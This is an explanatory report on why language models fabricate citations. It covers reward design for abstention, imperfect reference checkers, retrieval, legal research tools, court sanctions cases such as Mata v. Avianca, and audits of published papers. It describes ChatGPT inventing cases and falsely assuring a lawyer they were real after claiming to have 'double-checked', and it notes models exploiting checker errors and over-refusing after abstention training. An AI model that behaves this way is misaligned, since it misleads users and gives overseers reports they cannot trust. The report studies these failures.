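A model trained to abstain may refuse questions it could have answered, as the R-Tuning results show. The simplest cause is a penalty for wrong answers that is too high for the user's purpose. Training can also make the model abstain too often because abstaining always earns the same reward, while the reward for answering depends on the model finding the right answer.

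*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for refusing that varies by question. The reward is one minus the model's estimated chance of success, so refusing a question with an 80% chance earns 0.2 and refusing one with a 10% chance earns 0.9. The method also deducts from the reward when the model starts refusing too often overall.

A model asked for five references can name two and leave the other three blank, which is more useful than declining the whole request. But training a model to do this requires a reward for each entry. TruthRL gives a single reward for the whole answer, so it would treat a list with four real references and one invented reference as either right or wrong.

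### Checkers that make mistakes

A reward based on checking references depends on the checker's accuracy. Suppose a program rejects 20% of real references, perhaps because its databases lack them, and passes 5% of false ones. A reference with a 95% chance of being real then passes 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 76% of the time. The table shows its expected reward with a perfect checker and with this one.

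| Penalty for a rejected reference | Perfect checker | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.50 | −1.38 |

With a penalty of 9, the model does best by never citing anything, because even a reference that is certain to be real passes the check only 80% of the time. Harsh penalties therefore need a very accurate checker. Databases also lack obscure works more often than famous ones, so in practice the model would learn to avoid real but obscure sources.

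Errors of this size are realistic. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of the references in AI survey papers were phantoms, but a second audit, working from the papers' source files, put the fabrication rate at about 0.14%. If a reward had used the first method, most of the references it penalized would have been real. *CiteAudit* finds that existing checkers often wrongly flag real references that have unusual formatting, so a model could raise its reward by tidying its formatting.

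Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder still. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a test in which models verified citations almost perfectly when they could read the source, but only 66% to 80% of the time when it was behind a paywall. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) finds that models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page. Training that used such a model as the checker would fully reward a legal citation to the right case even if the page number was a guess.

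Training repeats a checker's errors many times. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) used a checker with 83.9% accuracy on its benchmark to make about 300,000 judgments in one training run. At that accuracy, about 48,000 of the judgments would be wrong. Random errors would mostly slow training down, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones.

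### A prompt that forbids abstention

The tenant's instruction to "Always cite the specific section" conflicts with this training, which rewards the model for admitting that it lacks a source. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to decline to give a reference when it lacks one and then tested it with a prompt that demands one.

In He and colleagues' threshold experiments, TruthRL's abstention rate hardly changed with the stated target. The model that Wu and colleagues trained kept refusing even when the prompt set the threshold at zero, which meant guessing carried no penalty. Learned abstention can evidently persist when the prompt gives the model no reason to abstain. However, both models failed to respond to a number in the prompt, and they might still obey a direct order to name a source.

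The method that He and colleagues developed makes the opposite outcome more likely. They set the target to zero in about a tenth of the training prompts, to represent a user who requires an answer. A model that learns this well should guess when told to. That is reasonable for a quiz, where the user knows the answer is a guess. The tenant who writes "always cite" probably wants a real section, not an invented one, but a model could easily treat the two requests alike.

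A developer could train for that difference by including prompts that demand references, some for sources that do not exist, and penalizing false references equally whatever the prompt demands. The model would then get a higher reward for writing "I can't name a section" than for inventing one. It would also refuse some users who want its best guess, so the developer would have to decide which wording counts as asking for a guess.

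## Whether searching for sources removes the problem

A model with a search tool can look up which section of an Act covers wear and tear instead of relying on what it learned in training. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and most commercial chatbots now offer some form of it.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the tenant sends the demanding prompt to a chatbot that can search. The model writes a query, such as "tenancy deposit wear and tear statute", and a search engine returns a list of titles, links and short snippets. The system opens some of the pages and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes its answer and attaches references, either as it writes or in a separate pass at the end.

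The right section number may now be in the text that the model is continuing, so copying it is often the most probable continuation. But unless the developer restricts citations to the documents the system fetched, a false reference can still get in:

- The model may not search at all. When Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked for the details of well-known papers, GPT-5 skipped the search 12.2% of the time.
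- The search may find nothing relevant, and the model may answer anyway. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists this as "abstention failure".
- The model may answer from memory and attach a citation that merely looks plausible. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), weakening certain components inside a model removed 9 of 13 wrong citations with only a small loss of correct answers, so citing and answering seem to be partly separate processes.
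- The model may find the right work and garble its details.

Rao and Callison-Burch gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full bibliographic entry for each. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. Most of the errors were omissions, with 10.1% of fields missing and 1.8% invented. Page numbers were right for 93.2% of popular papers but only 41.4% of recent ones, although the models searched for nearly all the recent papers. Since every prompt named a real paper, the test measures how often models with search make errors when citing real papers, not how often they invent papers.

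### Legal research tools in 2024

Sellers of legal research tools once claimed that retrieval prevented hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024, published in a law journal in 2025) on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

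The researchers registered 202 questions in advance and ran them between March and May 2024. Eighty were general legal research questions, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. On a sample of 48, another grader who had not seen the original grades agreed with 85.4% of them.

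The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and Westlaw's hallucinated most often. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of them accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, meaning that it declined to answer or gave no source.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claims. The range therefore does not measure how often the tools invent cases, although Naboulsi lists it among rates of citation fabrication. Only one of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues print involves a provision that does not exist. Most of the others misdescribe real cases, some by stating the opposite of what the court held. The range is also a rate per answer, which may put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because longer answers have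 more room for mistakes. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

GPT-4, answering without search, hallucinated more often than any of the tools. But the tools received only the question, while GPT-4 was also instructed, much like in the tenant's prompt, to be precise, cite case law and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary". The instruction was meant to make its answers comparable with those of tools built to cite. Because only GPT-4 received it, retrieval may not account for the whole gap.

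### References and links that do not exist

The effect of search is clearer in tests of newer models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 in "thinking" mode and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without web search, in three-turn conversations where every prompt demanded inline citations. On questions drawn from research papers, search cut the share of claims with a failed reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. A reference failed if the work did not exist or its details were wrong, so these failures include errors in citing real works.

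Search removed about four fifths of the bad references, even though every prompt demanded citations. With 6% or 7% of references still bad, many answers that make a dozen cited claims would contain at least one.

Search-enabled systems can also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* checked the links from ten systems, most of them released in 2025. It counted a link as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of links were counted as hallucinated. The paper calls these figures lower bounds, but they could also include real pages that went offline without being archived. A reference with a dead link may also name a real work.

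The same study found more hallucinated links from research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, than from ordinary search-enabled models (10.7% against 4.8%). The difference comes from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and had a hallucination rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary models. Google's agent included about 113 links per report, so a reader would have received about 15 invented addresses in each one, compared with one or two from OpenAI's.

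A specialised tool can do better still, at least on a small test. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, an assistant that answers medical questions from published literature. They classed 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 citations and 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the default version of ChatGPT-5 did worse than OpenEvidence, fabricating 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) on orthopaedic guidelines.

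### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues also checked whether each cited source supported the claim. They report the share of claims that had either a failed reference or a source that did not support them. Subtracting the share with failed references gives the last two rows of the table, which show the share of claims whose reference was sound but did not support them.

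| Claims on research questions | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Sound reference, unsupported claim | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Sound reference, supported claim | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

Search halved the share of unsupportive citations for Opus 4.5 and left it almost unchanged for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and a paper's details are often only in the PDF. The middle row is also less certain than the top one, because their automatic judge matched human labels on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of judgments about support.

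Search helped less on legal questions. With search, the share of claims with either failure fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus 4.5 but rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2.

Search-enabled models often cite pages that don't support their claims, even when nobody demands citations. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The system prompt set no number, format or preferred type of source. In 30.6% of the 761,495 citations that the researchers could evaluate, the model's claim distorted the cited page or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. The researchers excluded pages they could not fetch, so the study doesn't measure how many links were invented.

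Part of the problem is that models often cite pages they have not opened. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) compared seven model configurations using the same search results and found that they wrote between 2.6% and 76.0% of their answers without opening any page. Citations were unfaithful to their source 6.4% of the time when the model had seen only snippets, and 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Models may open pages more readily for some questions than for others, so reading may not explain the whole difference. Both rates are far below Seo and colleagues' 30.6%, which comes from different questions and a different scoring scheme.

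Research agents can also introduce unsupported claims and citation errors after reading their sources. In these systems, some models summarise pages, others write notes from the summaries, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to the step that introduced them. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors. About 31% of these were statements that nothing in its input supported. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source that was in the notes.

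Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information, and replaced the notes with snippets from the original pages. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points. This suggests that wording still has some effect when a system can search, although one of the two changes was to the input rather than the instructions.

### Demanding a number or an exact place

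The clearest evidence on demanding prompts comes from studies by Naboulsi and by Chen Zhao and colleagues, but the models they tested had nothing to search. No published experiment appears to have asked a search-enabled model the same open question with and without a demand for an exact section or page.

There is more evidence about the effect of the number of references requested. *PaperAsk* (2025) asked chatbots with web access to find named papers and return their details. When a prompt asked for several papers at once, GPT-5 refused in 66% of cases and Gemini fabricated entries, although the same papers caused no trouble when requested one at a time. All of the papers existed and were easy to find by title, so requesting more references at once can lead to refusals or fabrication even when a search engine can find them all.

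*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* suggests the same for open requests. On cardiology topics, none of the tools fabricated a reference in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry. Nine of the ten came from one emerging topic that called for 22 articles, so the subject may have mattered as much as the length. ChatGPT-5 may also have searched for the early entries and filled in the later ones from memory. *GhostCite*, which varied both the number of references and the use of search, found that the number had no consistent effect.

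In Seo and colleagues' data, by contrast, as the number of citations per answer rose, the share that distorted their source fell from 35% to 28%, while the share from unsuitable types of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question, rose from 22% to 31%. But the models determined how many citations to give, so the pattern may not hold when a model has to reach a quota.

The closest evidence on citing exact locations comes from tests where the model must point to the passage that supports each claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compared several ways of producing such citations. One change of method raised a Qwen model's score for finding the exact passage from 6.2 to 24.2 out of 100, but lowered its score for finding the right document from 58.1 to 49.3. The same change lowered a Gemma model's passage score and raised its document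 score. Finding the right passage and finding the right document are evidently separate skills, and a method that improves one may worsen the other.

For the rest, there are only predictions, which depend on why models fabricate references. If the main cause is missing knowledge, demanding precise citations should do little harm when the search returns enough relevant documents, but more when it returns too few. If the main cause is obedience, a model told to give six sources will give six even when the search has found only three, but should stop at three when told to give "up to six". If training has rewarded models for looking well sourced, "up to six" should help less, because each extra reference still makes the answer look better. Missing knowledge alone does not explain PaperAsk's result well.

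Search should also change the kind of error, whether the cause is obedience or reward. A model that needs three more sources can take them from its search results instead of inventing them, and the easiest way to fill the list is with real pages that have little to do with the claim. Counting fabricated references would then make the problem appear solved even though the answers were no better.

An experimenter could test these explanations by fixing the search results. They would give every model the same ten documents, three of them relevant, and ask for six sources, for up to six, or for sources without specifying a number. They would then repeat the test with six relevant documents. Counting fabricated references separately from citations that don't support the claims they're attached to would show which explanation fits.

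The effect of demanding an exact section probably depends on what the search returns. If the tenant's chatbot opens the Act itself, the section number is on the page, and asking for it may help by making the model find the relevant passage. If it opens a letting agent's blog that mentions only "the Act", the model has to leave the number out or supply one from memory, and "always cite the specific section" pushes it towards supplying one.

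### Looking references up afterwards

Software can also check an answer after the model has written it. *CheckIfExist* (2026) searches for each reference in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and returns a result within seconds. A program can similarly check court cases against a collection such as CourtListener, and statutes against the official text.

These lookups catch most invented works. When Badalova and Mayr ran CheckIfExist on their 104 references, it flagged 31 of the 33 problematic ones, but also 34 of the 71 sound ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a similar tool that caught the great majority of a set of confirmed fabrications from NeurIPS papers. The few it missed closely resembled a single real paper.

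Checking links is simpler, and a model can do it while it works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* gave three models a tool that tests whether a link is live. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, so the benefit depends on whether the model acts on the results.

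Looking up a source can also correct details in its citation. Rao and Callison-Burch let two of the three models they tested fetch the publisher's record for each paper. With that record to hand, GPT-5 got every field right in 69.2% of entries, up from 46.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70.4%, up from 53.0%. A second setup looked up the record separately and then had the model revise its entry. It brought the figure for all three models to 78.3%, but it started from the benchmark's own link or DOI for the paper, which an ordinary user may not have. Both results probably overstate how well the lookup tool works, because the researchers had also used it to build much of the answer key.

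None of these checks compares the source with the claim. A catalogue record holds a title, authors and a year, so a reference that matches it will pass regardless of the sentence that cites it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided, so a case-law database would confirm the citation.

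Catching that error requires reading the opinion, and language models can do some of that reading. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested them on legal briefs, where the hardest errors to detect were citations to the wrong page of the right case. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 caught 51.5% of these errors. A stricter prompt, which told it to look for the quoted words and for support on the cited page, raised this to 87.0%. But false alarms on good citations also rose, from 16.1% to 30.8%, so a lawyer using the stricter prompt would have to reread nearly a third of the good citations.

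## Fabricated references in court filings and published papers

Readers who find a fabricated reference in a court filing or a published paper see only what someone chose to submit, without the full record of prompts and answers that researchers have in an experiment. The prompt usually stays private, except in a few court cases where a lawyer or an expert witness had to explain what went wrong.

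### The lawyer's requests in *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart on an international flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it was filed after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, an air travel treaty. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's research database gave him limited access to federal cases, so in early 2023 he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine".

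Schwartz later filed his chat history, and Judge Castel quoted the main requests in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). In the first, Schwartz told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention. ChatGPT responded with a general discussion that cited no cases. It said the answer depends on the country where the claim is brought, and concluded that bankruptcy does pause the limitations period.

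Schwartz then asked ChatGPT to "provide case law in support". According to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), in which his own lawyers argued against sanctions, the reply listed three cases with citations, summaries and long, favourable quotations. Schwartz's other requests included "show me specific holdings in federal cases", "show me more cases" and "give me some cases". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

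Schwartz asked first for an argument, then for case law, then for specific holdings, and ChatGPT invented cases only once he asked for cases. This fits Naboulsi's finding that asking for references increases fabrication. The exchange gives little evidence of whether the added demand for specific holdings had an effect, because the chat already contained invented cases by then and ChatGPT was continuing that text.

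Every request also assumed that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. The first was an instruction to argue one side, although Maulsby and colleagues describe it as "a broad question about tolling". No quoted request asked whether any court had accepted the argument, or allowed the answer that none had. Avianca's lawyers pointed out that Schwartz had cited no existing authority for the argument, so there may have been no real case to find.

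The invented citations contain pieces of real ones. Schwartz relied most on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, whose volume and page number belong to an unrelated case. The *Varghese* opinion that ChatGPT later generated cites other cases, some invented and some real but irrelevant. Two of the invented citations combine a real case's name and volume number with the wrong series of law reports. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is in volume 516 of the Supreme Court's reports, but the false citation puts it in volume 516 of the Federal Reporter, which covers the appeals courts. *In re BDC 56 LLC* is in volume 330 of the Federal Reporter, but the false citation puts it in volume 330 of the bankruptcy reports. We would expect this pattern if models assemble false references from remembered pieces.

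### Asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real

In March 2023, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. In April, Judge Castel ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to provide copies. Schwartz, one of those lawyers, went back to ChatGPT and asked for six of the opinions. According to Maulsby and colleagues, ChatGPT responded "Certainly!" and generated text labeled a "brief excerpt", and Schwartz's firm filed the results with the court.

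The software developer Simon Willison tried to repeat this step in late May 2023, nearly three months after the filing that first cited the cases. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), he reports that the same request for a summary of *Varghese* sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes an apology that ChatGPT could find no such case. A single chat history therefore can't show how often a prompt leads even the same model to invent material.

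Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and could be found in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. One reply included the words "Upon double-checking". Willison points out that ChatGPT had no way to double-check anything, and that a claim to have done so is just a likely continuation of a question like that.

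It is unclear whether these replies misled Schwartz. In May, Schwartz (2023) swore in *Affidavit* that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he asked before he filed the cases. In June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

On June 22, 2023, Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, his firm and Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion.

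### Two later cases with the prompts on record

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a dispute over a hoverboard, a lawyer uploaded a draft motion to his firm's in-house AI tool and asked it to add cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) quotes his prompts. He wrote "add to this Motion in Limine Federal Case law from Wyoming" on the requirements for such motions, which ask a judge to keep evidence from the jury. He then asked for "more case law" and for a paragraph, also citing federal cases from Wyoming, on why the jury should not hear about a discarded cigarette. Eight of the nine cases in the filing did not exist.

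Federal courts across the United States have explained the requirements for these motions, so a model could probably recall some real cases, but far fewer of them come from Wyoming. Restricting the request to one court may therefore have had much the same effect as a strict date range. The order is not enough to confirm this, because nobody ran the request without the restriction.

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on political deepfakes, the state's expert witness accidentally prompted GPT-4o to add references. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, had given it a list of bullet points to turn into paragraphs, some with the note "[cite]" to remind himself to add a reference later. The law firm Dechert (2024) recounts that GPT-4o replaced the notes with references, including two to articles that did not exist. A third citation named the wrong authors. In a statement quoted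 in Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations*, Hancock says he overlooked the invented articles because his reminders had disappeared.

Hancock's note, unlike the prompt in Naboulsi's experiment, did not specify a number or format for the citations, but it still led to invented articles. This shows that a model can invent references without such instructions, though not how often this happens.

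Court decisions rarely quote the prompt, though nobody appears to have counted how many do. A judge can establish that a case does not exist without seeing the prompt, and judges who ask about AI often want other information. In a patent case in December 2025, for example, the judge ordered lawyers to name the AI platform they had used and to state whether their client knew, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025).

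### More than 2,000 decisions

The fullest list of such decisions is a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the count at 129 in May 2025. The database held 1,545 cases by early June 2026 and, according to the legal technology company Vaquill, 2,184 on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Between June and October it grew by about five cases a day.

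Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Its total is not a count of fabricated references, because one decision can involve many false citations or another kind of invented content. The database also misses false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge did not mention.

Many of these people, like the tenant, have no lawyer. Willison's weblog quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who analysed the database in 2025 and found that people without a lawyer accounted for most of the US cases. One of them cited invented precedents when asking Wyoming's business court to dismiss a lawsuit. The Wyoming Chancery Court's *Order Striking Motion to Dismiss and Supporting Memorandum of Law* (2025) removed the motion and the memorandum from the case.

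### What courts punish

Courts don't object to the use of AI itself. Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool". The judge in *Kohls* made a similar point about Hancock's use of GPT-4o, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*. She still excluded his testimony in January 2025, the news site PPC Land reports.

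Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. In *Wadsworth*, the lawyer who typed the prompts lost his permission to appear in the case and had to pay $3,000. Two colleagues had to pay $1,000 each, according to the case list Legal AI Governance. Their signatures were on the motion, though they had typed no prompts and apparently never saw it. In *Mata*, LoDuca signed a filing that he had read only for style, and he had looked at none of the cases.

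Candour affects the penalty. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. The lawyers in *Wadsworth* withdrew their motion, admitted that the cases were invented and paid their opponents' costs of responding to it, and the court gave them credit for this. The courts also applied different tests. Castel had to find bad faith because he had raised the matter himself, while the Wyoming court only had to find that the lawyers had acted unreasonably.

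Courts can treat similar conduct differently. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (November 2026). The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. In *Wadsworth*, the local lawyer was fined despite not having seen the motion.

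None of these decisions depended on how anyone worded a prompt. Whether the prompt urged caution or demanded ten authoritative holdings, a lawyer who filed an invented case without checking it would be in breach, and one who looked up every case would not.

### Why court cases can't show the effect of wording

Nearly every lawyer who uses a chatbot for research asks it for cases, because a brief needs them. If 95 in 100 did so and the request had no effect on invention, about 95% of the invented cases would still follow such a request. To detect an effect, researchers would need the prompts behind filings whose cases were all real, but courts have no reason to ask for those prompts.

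The database also contains only false citations that someone caught, and exact ones are easier to catch. Avianca's lawyers could look up page 1339 of volume 925 and find a different case there, but a statement that "courts have generally agreed" would have left them no page to check. So even if vague prompts led to as much false law as precise ones, they would produce fewer entries in the database.

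User checking also biases the database, because an invented case reaches a judge only if the person filing it didn't look it up or ignored the result. People in a hurry may write blunter prompts and also check less. If so, blunt prompts would be common in the database even if they didn't make models invent more cases.

The known prompts come from people facing punishment. A full chat history, like the one Schwartz filed, is much better evidence than someone's memory of what they typed. Hancock's account of his notes is plausible but self-reported.

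### Fabricated references in published papers

Studies of published papers avoid one of these problems because they count correct references as well as false ones. The largest is by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, who count only the rise in untraceable references since chatbots appeared. They searched two large indexes, used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly parsed titles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. The table shows their estimates of hallucinated references for August 2025.

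| Repository | Share of references | Number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued after August. Nearly two thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample of papers and evidently scaled up the result. The two figures in the SSRN row imply about 40,000 references that month, a tenth of the repository's monthly average in the study, so the data for recent SSRN papers may be incomplete.

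Topaz and other researchers reported a second audit in a letter to *The Lancet* (2026). They confirmed fabrications one by one and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers from PubMed Central. According to Badalova and Mayr's summary, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Both audits found that the problem is growing, but their estimates of its size differ. The *Lancet* letter gives a rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025, according to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues found a rate of 0.27%. The papers in their PubMed Central sample average 51 references each, so that rate comes to about 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 27 times the *Lancet* figure.

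Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each audit could detect. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, about 97 million of 126 million. An invented reference is less likely to have one, so their count is close to a minimum. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues also call their figure conservative, but it depends on ordinary errors staying at their earlier level. If authors now cite more works that the indexes lack, or if the software parses newer reference lists less accurately, some of the increase has nothing to do with AI.

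Smaller audits with stricter checks found the same trend. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers on computing education. At the largest conference it covered, the count of such references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. In language technology, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated citation at three leading conferences over 2024 and 2025. Half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of them.

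### Where the false references come from and who stops them

The false references are spread thinly over many papers. In Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues' data, papers with a few untraceable references became much more common, while papers with at least half their references untraceable hardly did. This suggests that authors take a mix of real and invented references from a model and don't check them all. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had untraceable references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than senior authors on similar papers without them. Authors who know a field less well may find it harder to notice an invented reference.

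The evidence linking these references to AI is indirect. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated references. The correlation is 0.44, so differences in estimated AI use account for about a fifth of this variation between subfields. Tay attributes almost all the fabrications to general-purpose chatbots, but these audits examined finished papers, not the tools or prompts that produced them.

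The published rates also can't be compared directly with results from prompt experiments. Models often invent a fifth or more of their references in closed-book tests, while the published rates are all below 2%, but people still find many published references themselves and remove some of the false ones. The published rate can therefore rise even as models improve, if more authors use models or fewer check their references. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research agents may be responsible, though wider use of ordinary chatbots would produce a similar rise.

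Existing safeguards miss most of the false references. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with the published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

Like the courts, arXiv now punishes people who fail to check AI output. Authors can face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" of this failure, such as invented references. Tay notes that the chair of arXiv's computer science section announced this on social media and confirmed it in an interview, rather than on an official policy page.

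### How references affect readers' trust

An invented reference does more harm if it makes readers believe the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested whether citations affect trust, using 303 people recruited online. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers in at most three sentences. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and others saw five. Among those who saw citations, some got the top Google results for the answer, and the rest got links chosen at random from other people's questions.

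People trusted answers more when they had citations, even when the links were random, though they trusted random links less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. A user who demands a long list therefore increases the risk of false entries, and readers may not find the answer any more convincing.

Participants checked the sources for 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers with citations, and 58% of the people who saw citations never checked any. People who checked gave lower ratings, perhaps because the links disappointed them or because they checked answers they already doubted.

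The random links led to real pages on other subjects, so they resemble real citations that don't support a claim more than fabricated ones. The participants were also asking casual questions with nothing at stake, and a lawyer should be more careful. But Schwartz did look for the full text of *Varghese*, and when he couldn't find it, he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court.
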